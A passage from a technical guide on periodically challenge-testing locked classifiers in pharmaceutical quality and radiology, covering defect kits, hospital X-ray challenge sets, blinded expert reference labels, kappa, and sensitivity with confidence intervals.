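which is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2C/(\lambda h)}$. For example, if a round costs €15,000, drift begins once in two years, and undetected drift costs €20,000 a month, the best interval is six months. Volume and severity both enter through $h$. If a site processes four times as many cases, $h$ is four times as large, and the best interval falls by half, to three months.

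Nobody knows $\lambda$ for a newly deployed classifier, and it is hard to put a price on harm to patients, so a firm shouldn't present the result to an inspector as a calculation of the right interval. The square root is still a useful guide to how test frequency should scale. A firm that doubles its test frequency whenever its volume doubles is probably testing more often than it needs to, unless each case has also become riskier.

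Visual inspection provides a starting point for setting the test interval. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, an industry guide (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), recommends requalifying human inspectors at least every 12 months and automated machines every year, or every two years at the latest. These intervals suit equipment that firms also check at every batch. A deviation classifier has no such check and usually has a short record, so quarterly rounds would be a reasonable start. The firm could lengthen the interval after several good results, provided those rounds had a fair chance of detecting a problem.

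### How manufacturers use defect kits

Manufacturers test automated inspection machines by running kits of known defects through them, which is the best-established form of challenge testing. The way they maintain these kits is a good model for other fields.

A kit starts with the defect library that Annex 1 requires, a collection covering all known classes of defect. ECA Academy's *Which Test Sets are used in the 100% Visual Inspection?* describes how firms use this library to make sets for different purposes. Many firms make static defects such as cracks themselves and buy containers with particles from an outside supplier. An expert in ECA Academy's *New Q&A concerning Visual Inspection* recommends making static defects in-house because they should match the worst defects that the firm's own production machines cause. The quality assurance department checks and approves each set, whoever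 made it.

The next step is to find out how detectable each defect is. A particle may be in view on one run and behind the label or at the bottom of the vial on the next, so detection is a matter of probability, as USP's *Visual Inspection of Injections*, a chapter of the American pharmacopoeia, makes clear. Knapp's procedure, which Melchore and Berdovich (2012) describe in *Considerations for Design and Use of Container Challenge Sets*, uses 250 containers and at least 20 inspections of each. It sorts them by how often inspectors reject them:

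| Group | Probability of rejection | Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Below 0.3 | 170 |
| Grey zone | 0.3 to below 0.7 | 40 |
| Reject | 0.7 to 1.0 | 40 |

To qualify a machine, a firm runs the kit at least ten times and compares the machine's detection rates with those of qualified inspectors in each category. Posset and colleagues want the machine to do at least as well as the inspectors.

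Containers in the grey zone are not clear rejects, but Melchore and Berdovich consider them sensitive to subtle changes in the inspection process. A slightly dimmer lamp may halve the detection rate for a faint particle but leave the rate for a large crack at 100%. For a classifier, the equivalents are cases with scores close to the decision threshold. If an anchor set contains only easy cases, a small change in image processing can shift every score without changing any labels. The organisers should therefore include some borderline cases and record the scores as well as the labels.

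Challenge tests don't need to repeat runs on stored images, because a locked model gives the same answer each time it processes the same image. Repetition is worthwhile only if each run includes taking a new picture, as when a vial goes back under the camera.

In routine operation, manufacturers run a shorter functional kit before and after each batch, often with obvious defects such as large particles and empty containers. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* treats this as a check that cameras, lights and settings work. If the machine passes both times, the firm can reasonably conclude that it also worked in between. This reasoning holds for a broken lamp, which would still be broken at the second test, but not for a new kind of defect that appears mid-batch and isn't in the kit. A hospital or bank could also run a functional set of a dozen obvious cases every morning, but should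 not count a pass as evidence that the model handles difficult ones.

Manufacturers cover part of this gap by having inspectors manually examine a random sample of the containers that the machine has accepted from each batch. A critical defect in the sample triggers an investigation. Posset and colleagues suggest tracking these results over time as a continuous check on the machine. The sample can reveal a defect that nobody thought to put in the kit, if the defect is common enough to turn up and inspectors can see it.

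Kits also wear out. Melchore and Berdovich say stable sets filled with a watery solution remain useful for three to five years, though small particles can clump sooner. Posset and colleagues recommend cleaning kits after use, checking them at least every six months, keeping a logbook for each, and adding new defects as the firm identifies them. ECA Academy also wants the containers renumbered regularly so inspectors can't remember which are defective. Marking the defective units with ultraviolet ink alone is not enough, because people with a little experience soon spot the marks.

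The labels on an anchor set's stored records need periodic checks because they can become outdated. After a change in diagnostic criteria, a set that still has the old diagnoses will count a model's correct answers as errors.

### The parts of a challenge set

A challenge set for a classifier needs several parts, because no single way of choosing cases answers every question.

| Part | How the organisers choose it | What the result can show |
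|---|---|---|
| Random sample | By lot from everything processed since the last round | How often the model agrees with experts in current use |
| New class | From the new product, site or equipment, at random if there are enough cases | Whether the model works there |
| Rare and severe cases | By actual consequences, or on the advice of experts | Whether it misses the cases that matter most |
| Seeded cases | Made for the test, or from the past with a settled answer | Whether the system handles a known case correctly |
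| Anchor set | Once, and then unchanged | Whether the system still gives its earlier outputs |

The random sample is the only part that gives a fair estimate of agreement across all current use, but it contains few rare cases. Suppose one deviation in ten involves packaging, and one in 20 of those is serious. A random sample of 200 deviations will contain one serious packaging deviation on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none.

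The organisers can correct this by adding severe cases, but they must then report the results for random and severe cases separately. If the model agrees with the experts on 95 of 100 random cases and 50 of 100 severe ones, the pooled agreement is 72.5%, which describes neither ordinary use nor severe cases.

At the packaging site, searching for severe cases by words such as "sterile" would have missed the same deviations as the model. It would be better to start from consequences, such as a rejected batch, a complaint or a recall, and trace them back to the reports. A search for cases where the model had low confidence would miss the errors made with high confidence. For a classifier that screens articles or loan applications, the sample must also include rejected cases.

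Seeded cases have known answers, and putting them into the live stream tests the staff and the surrounding software as well as the model. But they could also be mistaken for real cases. A made-up side-effect report could reach a regulator, or an invented deviation could hold up a real batch. A firm that seeds live traffic therefore needs to count its test cases before and after the test as strictly as a manufacturer counts the items in a defect kit. Running the cases on a separate copy of the system removes the danger of a mix-up, but the test will miss faults in the live connections.

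The proportion of difficult cases matters more for people than for the model. According to Melchore and Berdovich, Knapp found that human inspectors became sensitised when rejects exceeded 25% of the set, while machines are immune to this. Posset and colleagues report that kits typically contain around 10% defective units. Organisers should therefore include enough ordinary cases that the experts deciding a challenge set don't come to expect a serious one each time.

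### Early work on a hospital challenge set

In *The Challenge Dataset*, a December 2022 preprint, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues tried a set of this kind on chest X-rays at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The hospital was considering a commercial classifier that would flag abnormal X-rays for radiologists to read first.

The method has five steps. The hospital decides exactly what it will use the model for. It then chooses categories of difficult cases and sets the number of images for each, with more images where it can tolerate less of a shortfall. Next it compiles and labels the images. Finally it runs the model, calculates the results, and has a radiologist examine the errors. At Trillium, the set came to 410 images in six categories, and the commercial model produced these results:

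| Category | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figures | – | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| Random recent images | 250 | 75.2% | 82.9% |
| Poor image quality | 40 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% | – |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50.0% | – |
| A single finding | 20 | 50.0% | – |
| Collapsed lung, with or without a chest tube | 40 | 60.0% | – |

On random images, sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points below the developer's figure and specificity was 10.5 points below. The sensitivity shortfall grew to 43.4 points on critical findings and 45.9 points on unusual ones. Three other classifiers that the researchers trained on public datasets also did worse on these categories than on random images, with sensitivity between 25% and 35% for unusual findings.

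The figures for the small categories are rough. For unusual findings, the 95% confidence interval ran from 27% to 73%, so there is little point in ranking the difficult categories. Still, 20 images were enough to establish that the figure for unusual findings is far below 95.9%.

Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The commercial software covered ten conditions of the lungs, their lining and the space between them, while the hospital wanted to find any abnormality. A bone disease that the developer never claimed the software could detect could therefore count as a miss. The result would still be a valid warning for the hospital, which planned to use the model on all patients, but it would overstate how much the software had deteriorated on its original task.

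Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapse. The chest-tube category tested for this shortcut. The commercial model detected the collapse in 12 of 20 cases with a tube and 12 of 20 without, which gave no sign of the shortcut, although 20 images per group could easily hide a moderate difference. The test was useful mainly because it showed that the model missed 40% of collapsed lungs in both groups.

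All the categories of difficult cases except poor image quality contained only abnormal images, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms on difficult normal cases. Diagnostic Imaging reports on a study of commercial chest X-ray tools that suggests these errors also need testing. On X-rays with four or more findings, the tools raised more false alarms for airspace disease, a clouding of the lung, and their specificity fell to between 27% and 69%. Sanayei and colleagues' model, by contrast, missed many abnormalities that occurred alone. A hospital that tests only isolated abnormalities, or only images with many findings, could misjudge where its model is weak.

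Sanayei and colleagues tested before deployment, so their study doesn't show what a second or third round would find. They suggest that a hospital could use the weaknesses it found as targets for later monitoring. Published reruns of the method, at Trillium or elsewhere, are hard to find. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) covers a later comparison of seven products for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays, in which sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. The comparison confirms that products still differ widely, but it did not follow any product over time.

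The preprint also estimates the effort needed to collect the test set. The 410 images were about 1% of the roughly 40,000 studies that the hospital performs each year. If radiologists flagged suitable cases as they came across them, they would collect over 80% of the set in six months and 96% in a year, but the rest would take up to three years. The researchers haven't checked this estimate at other hospitals. If it holds, a hospital can't assemble a completely new set of rare cases every quarter. It should instead keep a running file, and radiologists should flag cases before they see the model's output, so that the file doesn't fill up with errors that were easy to notice.

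### Cases with no correct label, and artificial cases

At Trillium, all four classifiers passed a case of pneumomediastinum as normal. This condition, air in the space between the lungs, can indicate a surgical emergency. In another case, a patient with sickle cell disease had dense bones throughout the chest. None of the classifiers detected the bone disease, but one reported a clouded lung, which was judged wrong in the audit, and another reported an enlarged heart. Both results counted as correct because the classifiers were scored only on whether they called the image abnormal.

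Cases outside the model's list of labels therefore belong in the set, but they need separate scoring because the model has no correct label for them. The organisers can check whether each case ends up somewhere safe. A vial inspection machine that rejects a vial with a new kind of defect has handled it safely, even if it labels the defect a scratch. Some machines also have a "grey channel", which Posset and colleagues describe as an outlet for units with an unclear result, such as those in which air bubbles look like particles. People can re-inspect these units later. If a classifier has an "undecided" output, the organisers can count how many unfamiliar cases receive it and how many receive an ordinary label.

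Artificial cases can help when real ones are rare, because their correct answers are known and the organisers can make as many as they need. For conventional software that measures size and contrast, a well-made imitation is often good enough. Imitations are riskier for AI-based inspection, according to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, because a neural network may rely on very subtle features. It gives the example of a freeze-dried cake of medicine, whose crystals reflect light, and a matt plaster copy. A network trained on such copies may learn to recognise plaster, and would then do very well on a test kit from the same workshop even if it performed poorly on the real product.

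Artificial text has the same problem. If a quality manager invents 20 serious deviations, all 20 will have that person's vocabulary and will probably state the danger more plainly than a tired operator would. Artificial cases are best for narrow questions, such as whether the model changes its rating when someone removes the word "sterile" from a report. The organisers should score them separately from real cases and replace them once enough real ones have occurred.

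### Leakage, reuse and tuning

Keeping test records out of the training data, as draft Annex 22 requires, isn't always enough to make a test independent. Two photographs of the same cracked vial are different files, but a model trained on one will easily classify the other. Under the draft, firms should therefore also avoid reusing the same physical objects unless their features are independent. In *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications*, a draft list, the Danish medicines inspector Alstrup (2021) asks for evidence that no test data came from the same subjects as the training data. A firm should split its data by vial, patient or incident before splitting them by record. For deviations, an original report and its follow-ups should all go in either the training data or the test data.

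Testing a locked model doesn't change it, so testers can reuse the anchor set for years. Reuse becomes a problem when people use the scores to choose or change models. Suppose that developers prepare 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and pick the one that scores best on the same 200 cases. If the versions make their errors independently, the winner will score about 94% on average, and the extra four points are luck. The effect is smaller when versions share many errors, as versions of one model usually do. It occurs even if the developers never train on the test cases. Draft Annex 22 sets no limit on how often a firm may use the same test data.

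Suppliers can exploit a known set more directly. Drug manufacturers often send test kits to several makers of inspection machines to compare them on the same defects, as *Mastering AVI Implementation via Feasibility Study Test Kits* by Wilco, one of those makers, explains. The comparison is fair if each supplier has the kit for the same time, but an engineer who has the kit can adjust the camera and software until the machine finds every unit in it. The buyer then needs a different kit to qualify the machine. In an interview with PharmTech, the visual inspection specialist Shabushnig similarly recommends testing human inspectors on a different set from the one used to train them.

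A supplier still needs enough information about a failure to correct it. The organisers can describe the problem, for example that the model underrates packaging deviations, and share some of the fresh cases that revealed it. The next round then needs new cases from the same class. The anchor set and any fresh cases not needed for the correction stay inside the organisation.

Even a well-protected anchor set has to change eventually, when products disappear or labels become outdated. The set is meant to keep scores comparable over time, and ECA Academy's *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* describes the manufacturers' qualification kit as a standardised reference with the same purpose. If the organisers replaced the whole set at once, they couldn't tell whether a lower score came from the model or from harder cases. Instead, they can run both the old and new sets on the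 same version of the model for one round. The difference between the two scores shows how much harder the new set is, and later rounds can use the new set alone.

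## Obtaining expert decisions that can serve as a reference

Every case in the challenge set needs a correct answer. Reusing the risk classes or diagnoses already in the organisation's records would cost nothing, but the people who wrote them have often seen the model's output first. The organisers therefore need new decisions, which they can obtain in five steps:

1. They choose experts who know the kind of case in the set. For packaging deviations, at least one should have worked in packaging. People who built the model or approved the same deviations in routine work should not take part.
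2. They remove the model's output from the case files, along with anything that gives it away.
3. At least two experts decide each case separately, on a form that also offers "none of these" and "cannot tell".
4. The organisers settle disagreements by a method that they fixed in advance.
5. They record each expert's original decision and reasons, the settled answer, and the version of the written decision rule. Expert standards change over time, and without the version nobody can tell later which standard a label reflects.

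Hiding a classifier's output from the experts can require changing the order of the cases as well as removing labels. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on CT scans at a large academic hospital system. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, and the reading software shows an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious area. An expert who received the scans in queue order could guess many of the tool's answers even with the alerts and heat maps removed, so the organisers should shuffle the cases.

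The deviation classifier's follow-up questions could also subtly influence the expert's decision, because they affect which facts are in the file. If the questions suited sterile manufacturing, the file may lack the facts that make a packaging error dangerous. A blinded expert could then underrate the error for the same reason as the model. Experts need the original records and a way to request more information.

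Experts may have information that the model did not. A radiologist who has the patient's history will sometimes disagree with a model that receives only the image. The model's decision is still an error for the patient, but the organisers should mark such cases, because retraining on more images will not supply the history.

When two experts disagree, a third can decide the case without seeing their answers, and the majority decision becomes the reference. Discussion helps when one expert has overlooked a fact, but a junior expert may simply defer to a senior one. It is therefore sensible to get the third decision first and discuss only the cases where all three experts chose different ratings. Using a language model as the third judge raises separate problems.

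### Why an approval is not an independent label

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those, the share of mammograms that the readers rated correctly fell sharply:

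| Readers | Before the fall | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary information is called automation bias. The experiment probably exaggerates how strong the bias is in everyday practice, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, and the researchers had deliberately built up trust. It still shows that even senior experts need to be blinded to the machine's recommendations. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and the least experienced doctors were again the most likely to follow wrong advice.

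Other experiments found much weaker effects. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these, Collab-CXR. 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past cases under four conditions: the image alone, with clinical history, with AI predictions, or with both. Some radiologists saw different cases in each condition, while others saw the same cases again. Five chest specialists outside this group supplied the reference.

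Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the 15 findings for which AI predictions were available. The radiologists' yes-or-no answers matched the panel's 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the experiment, which concluded that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. However, an average accuracy that barely changes can hide changes in what doctors decide to do. Patel, in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, found that radiologists with access to the AI had higher odds of recommending treatment or follow-up than those with the history alone.

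Results also differ between professions. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

An organisation that scores its model against reviewers' approvals of its outputs doesn't know how many of those approvals reflect the reviewer's own judgement. Suppose blinded experts would agree with a poor model in 60% of cases, but reviewers accept 80% of its outputs without forming their own view. If they judge the rest as blinded experts would, the approval records will show agreement of $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6$, or 92%.

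To study a tool that detects blood clots, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 117,063 hospital scans and 389 radiologists. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year after it arrived, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have begun to defer to it, and the data don't show which. In either case, a hospital that treated acceptance as accuracy would have recorded an improvement from 70% to 88%. The acceptance rate also depends on who is on duty, because some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them.

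Routine reviewers can still produce usable labels if the software withholds the model's output until they have entered a decision. The first decision becomes the label, and any later change measures the model's influence. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* decided first and then saw the AI's verdict and heat map. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points where the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) where it was incorrect. Warnings about AI errors can reduce this influence, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, whose experiments used fictitious syndromes. However, a label from a warned reviewer who has already seen the model's output is still not independent of it.

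Labels that experts make by correcting a model's draft have the same weakness. In *A deep-learning-based framework for identifying and localizing multiple abnormalities and assessing cardiomegaly*, six senior radiologists first annotated 8,000 chest X-rays themselves. A model trained on these then produced draft annotations for further images, and two tiers of radiologists corrected the drafts. This is an efficient way to label training data, but in a challenge test, a plausible error in the draft could survive into the reference. If the draft came from the model being tested, that model's error would then be scored as correct.

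### Measuring how far experts agree

Independent double decisions also tell the organisers how far they can trust the reference. The plain share of matching decisions is too flattering, because two people who call almost everything "not high" will agree most of the time whatever the cases contain. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement $p_e$ is what would result if each expert used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two experts might rate 100 serious-looking deviations as follows:

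| | Expert B: high | Expert B: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: high | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Expert A: not high | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 deviations, so $p_o = 0.85$. By chance, both would say "high" in $0.50 \times 0.45 = 0.225$ of cases and "not high" in $0.50 \times 0.55 = 0.275$, so $p_e = 0.50$. Kappa is therefore $0.35/0.50 = 0.70$. With three ordered ratings, a weighted version of kappa can penalize a disagreement between low and high more than one between medium and high.

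Kappa can be low when one class is rare, even if the experts are as accurate as they would be on a balanced set. Suppose two experts each err independently on 5% of cases, whatever the correct rating. They agree on 90.5% of cases, regardless of how common each class is. If the correct rating is high for half the cases, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. If it is high for only one in 20, each expert rates 9.5% of cases high, chance agreement rises to about 83%, and kappa falls to 0.45.

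The organisers should not compare kappa between a random sample and a set rich in severe cases, nor should they dismiss the lower figure as a quirk of the formula. In the sample with the lower kappa, half of each expert's "high" ratings are wrong, because the many ordinary cases produce as many false "high" ratings as there are true ones. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa shows readers where the experts disagree.

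In one measurement of expert agreement, reported by Martin, a single radiologist working without AI matched the panel on about 90% of findings. Some of that agreement probably came from cases where it was easy to see that a finding was absent.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found much lower agreement in a different setting. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each of two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and said whether they agreed with the existing label. Both accepted fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection. The paper reports that the radiologists differed from each other on 24 MIMIC-CXR images, but its counts of their individual objections imply 35. Kappa is about 0.60 with 24 disagreements and 0.41 with 35. For CheXpert, the same two calculations give 0.62 and 0.68. Both radiologists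 saw the label before judging it, so blinded readers might have differed more.

Published figures for deviation ratings and the coding of side effects seem scarce, and the radiology figures don't apply to these tasks. A firm can calculate its own figures from the double decisions in its first round, separately for each question the classifier answers.

### How errors in the reference distort the score

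Suppose that a model with two possible answers is right with probability $a$, that an expert errs with probability $e$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $e = 0.05$, agreement is 0.905. Even a perfect model would score only 0.95 against this expert. A firm that requires 95% agreement would probably fail the first model and might start retraining it, although the expert is wrong in half of the disagreements.

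Having two experts decide the same cases allows a rough correction for expert error. Two experts who err independently at the same rate $e$ disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of cases, so disagreement of 9.5% suggests an error rate of 5%. The organisers can then put this rate into the formula and solve for $a$.

Expert errors distort measured performance most for rare classes. Suppose 100 of 2,000 deviations truly deserve a high rating. An expert who errs on 5% of cases will recognise 95 of these and wrongly rate 95 of the other 1,900 as high. A perfect model will match only 95 of the expert's 190 high ratings, so its measured sensitivity will be 50%.

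This is a strong reason to pay for more than one expert. Suppose a third expert with the same error rate settles disagreements between two others, which occur in fewer than one case in ten. The reference is then wrong in only about 0.7% of cases, and the perfect model's measured sensitivity rises to 88%.

These figures assume that the model and the expert make mistakes independently. Without that assumption, agreement is $a - e + 2c$, where $c$ is the probability that both are wrong on the same case. In the example, this is $0.90 + 2c$. If the model and the expert make exactly the same mistakes, $c$ is 0.05 and the score is 100%, even though the model is wrong on one case in 20. Adding more experts won't reveal these mistakes if they make them too.

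In the public X-ray collections, for example, software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports and sometimes misread negative findings as positive. In one case, the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled the image "pneumonia". In MIMIC-CXR, at least one of Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists rejected the label on 71 images, and the original report supported the rejection for 61 of them. A model trained on such labels can score well when tested against other labels from the same software by repeating the software's mistakes.

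In a firm, the equivalent is a panel of the same people whose ratings trained the model. If they have always underrated label mix-ups, the model has probably learned to do the same, and the test will show agreement. At least one expert should come from outside that group, perhaps from another site.

Organisers can also inflate the score by rechecking only the cases where the model and the expert disagree. This corrects the expert errors that lowered the model's score but leaves those that raised it. If the model and the expert each err on 5% of cases and share half their errors, they agree on 95%. After a perfect recheck of the disagreements, the score rises to 97.5%, although the model's true accuracy is still 95%. Organisers therefore need to recheck a random sample of the agreements just as carefully.

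### The Knapp test and the human baseline

A firm needs a human baseline to apply the draft Annex 22's "no decrease" clause. Annex 1 similarly requires automated inspection to be "equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods", in a passage that Burazer and colleagues quote.

In visual inspection, the baseline comes from Knapp's procedure, in which people inspect the same units repeatedly. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug manufacturer LEO Pharma applied it at its site in Vernouillet, France. The firm made a kit in which 10% of the units contained a particle, such as glass, steel or fibre, in several sizes. Five inspectors each examined the whole kit ten times, so each unit's detection probability was estimated from 50 results.

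The comparison uses only the units in the reject zone, those that people detected at least 70% of the time. If there were three such units, with detection probabilities of 100%, 90% and 74%, the human baseline would be their average, 88%. The machine then inspects the same units repeatedly, and its average must be at least as high. Detecting faint particles that people usually miss does not raise its average, because units with those particles are outside the reject zone.

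LEO Pharma also wanted to know whether the machine was reacting to particles or to harmless air bubbles. With 50 runs and several cameras, that meant checking about 4,000 image sequences. According to tables published by Knapp and Abramson, fewer runs can be enough. If people and the machine both detect 88%, the firm needs 12 runs when there are 80 units in the reject zone and 31 runs when there are 30.

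An average can hide defects that the machine always misses. A machine that always detected 75 of the 80 units and never detected the other five would score 94% and pass, even though people found each of those five at least 70% of the time. If all five contained glass, patients would be worse off. PNNL, an American national laboratory, similarly warns that in non-destructive testing an average probability of detection may be too optimistic, and that a lower quantile of the results is a more cautious estimate. The firm should at least examine the machine's results for each type of defect and investigate any unit it consistently misses.

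Deviation ratings can't be confirmed physically, as a particle in a vial can, so the test needs two groups of people. The expert panel supplies the reference decisions. Members of the ordinary quality team decide the same cases at their usual pace and without the model, and their rate of agreement with the panel is the baseline. If the team agrees with the panel on 84% of packaging deviations and the model agrees on 88%, the model passes on average, but the firm should still compare the model with the team on the serious cases alone.

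A small firm may have to use the same experts both to form the reference and to be scored against it. It should score each expert against the consensus of the others, because an expert whose own vote helped to form the reference has an unfair advantage. Moehring and colleagues provide such a reference for Collab-CXR, an average of readings made without AI that leaves out the radiologist being assessed. Experts who have to decide the same cases again need time to forget them, and one of the Collab-CXR designs left at least two weeks between sessions.

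### Laboratory results and later outcomes

Laboratory tests can answer some questions better than a panel can. A laboratory can open a vial and identify the particle inside, while inspectors can only say what it looks like. But a laboratory cannot say how serious a deviation was. Firms also mostly order tests when they already suspect a problem, so the organisers should also send the laboratory some units that the model accepted.

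Later outcomes can also be persuasive, but they need careful interpretation. Among 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the clot-detection tool, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found 1,375 who had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan but the tool had not, both found no clot on 54% of the later scans.

The follow-up scans don't establish that the tool had been right all along, because a clot may have dissolved in the meantime, especially if the radiologist's diagnosis led to treatment. Only 3.8% of the patients returned, and doctors presumably didn't choose them at random. The radiologists who read the second scan could also see the tool's answer. The follow-up scans are therefore a poor reference by themselves, but they can help identify individual cases for a panel to review.

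For most chest conditions, no definitive diagnosis becomes available later, so Moehring and colleagues used a panel of five specialists. Each specialist gave probabilities for all 324 cases, and the dataset preserves their individual answers. The organisers of a challenge test should also keep individual answers, and they should decide how to combine them before seeing the model's results, because the method can affect the conclusions. Martin, for example, found that less accurate radiologists tended to gain more from AI. When he used the panel's median instead of its mean, the estimated association shrank from 0.685 to 0.484 percentage points per standard deviation of accuracy.

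If laboratory results or reliable outcomes exist for some cases in the set, the organisers can use them to check the panel's ratings. For example, if the experts rated ten deviations low and the batches later failed, the organisers should review the experts' other ratings before counting the model's disagreements with them as errors.

### When experts have no settled standard

Experts may disagree about a new product class because nobody has yet decided what counts as serious. If a new syringe's needle shield sometimes sits crooked, one expert may call the problem cosmetic and another may worry about needle injuries. A third expert's vote would break the tie, but a different third expert might have voted the other way.

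The experts' recorded reasons help show whether a disagreement comes from an oversight or from the lack of a clear rule. Adjudication can settle a case in which one expert missed a fact, but if both cite the same crooked shield and draw different conclusions, the firm has to write a rule. It can start with the first 20 or 30 deviations on the new line. Experts decide these separately, discuss their differences, and write a provisional rule with examples. They then apply the rule separately to fresh cases. If agreement is still poor, they revise the rule and try again. People continue to rate the new class without the model until agreement improves.

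Some cases will remain open even under a good rule. Rafferty and Rajan argue for keeping expert uncertainty in the labels instead of forcing every case into a yes or no. In a challenge test, the organisers can report the open cases separately. If the experts settle 22 of 30 cases and the model matches 20 of these, the result is 20 out of 22, with eight open. For the open cases, the organisers can still count how often the model chose the more cautious of the disputed ratings. They must not use the model's rating to break the tie, because that would score the model against itself.

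## Comparing the outputs and deciding how many cases are enough

Once the experts have settled the reference decisions, the organisers count how often each decision coincides with each possible model output. The table of these counts is the confusion matrix.

Suppose that a drug manufacturer uses a classifier to rate customer complaints as high, medium or low risk. The firm accepted it with a sensitivity of 95% for high-risk complaints. It has since launched an injection pen, a kind of product that was missing from the training data. For the next challenge test, the organisers select 300 complaints about the pen and get these counts:

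| Experts' rating | Model: high | Model: medium | Model: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 51 | 6 | 3 | 60 |
| Medium | 15 | 75 | 10 | 100 |
| Low | 3 | 13 | 124 | 140 |
| Total | 69 | 94 | 137 | 300 |

The usual measures need two classes. If the organisers merge medium and low into "not high", the model has 51 true positives ($TP$), nine false negatives ($FN$), 18 false positives ($FP$) and 222 true negatives ($TN$).

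| Measure | Formula | Pen complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | 51/60 = 85% |
| Specificity | $TN/(TN+FP)$ | 222/240 = 92.5% |
| Positive predictive value | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | 51/69 = 74% |

Positive predictive value is the share of the model's "high" ratings that are right, so staff can use it to judge how far to trust such a rating. PIC/S lists it, as precision, among suitable metrics.

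FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term "sensitivity" for comparisons with the best available method of establishing the condition. Manufacturers using a weaker reference should do the same calculation but call the result "positive percent agreement". An expert panel can provide a proper reference standard if it sets its criteria independently of the new test's results. If the firm's experts can barely agree on pen complaints, the firm should report the 85% as positive percent agreement.

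### Weighting errors by severity

Merging the two lower ratings hides a difference among the nine misses. The model rated six of them medium, which would still lead to an investigation, and three low, which might only lead to an entry in a file. To keep this difference, the organisers can give each kind of error a penalty $w_{ij}$, where $i$ is the experts' rating and $j$ the model's, and calculate the average over all $n$ cases:

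$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,n_{ij}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the count in the corresponding cell. The firm might assign 5 penalty points for a rating one step too low, 20 for two steps too low, and 1 for each step too high. The 300 complaints would then total 174 points, or 0.58 each. With sensitivity unchanged at 85%, the total would be 129 points if the model had rated all nine missed complaints medium, and 264 if it had rated them all low.

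The penalties are a judgement about harm, and the firm has to set them before anyone sees the results. Even then, a reduction in minor errors can offset dangerous errors in a weighted total. Developers could cut the total by 34 points by eliminating every rating that is too high, without catching one more high-risk complaint. The firm should therefore set a separate limit on high-risk complaints rated low. Draft Annex 22 permits this, since clause 4.2 allows different acceptance criteria for different subgroups.

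### What 60 cases can establish

The 60 high-risk complaints are a sample, and another 60 would have given a somewhat different figure. An exact, or Clopper-Pearson, confidence interval contains every sensitivity that is reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the value at which 51 or more catches would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit $p_U$ is the value at which 51 or fewer would be equally improbable:

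$$\sum_{k=51}^{60}\binom{60}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{60-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{51}\binom{60}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{60-k}=0.025.$$

The interval runs from about 73% to 93%. It excludes the accepted figure of 95%, so the organisers can conclude that the model's sensitivity is lower than that on high-risk pen complaints. If its sensitivity were still 95%, the model would miss nine or more of 60 such complaints only about 0.3% of the time.

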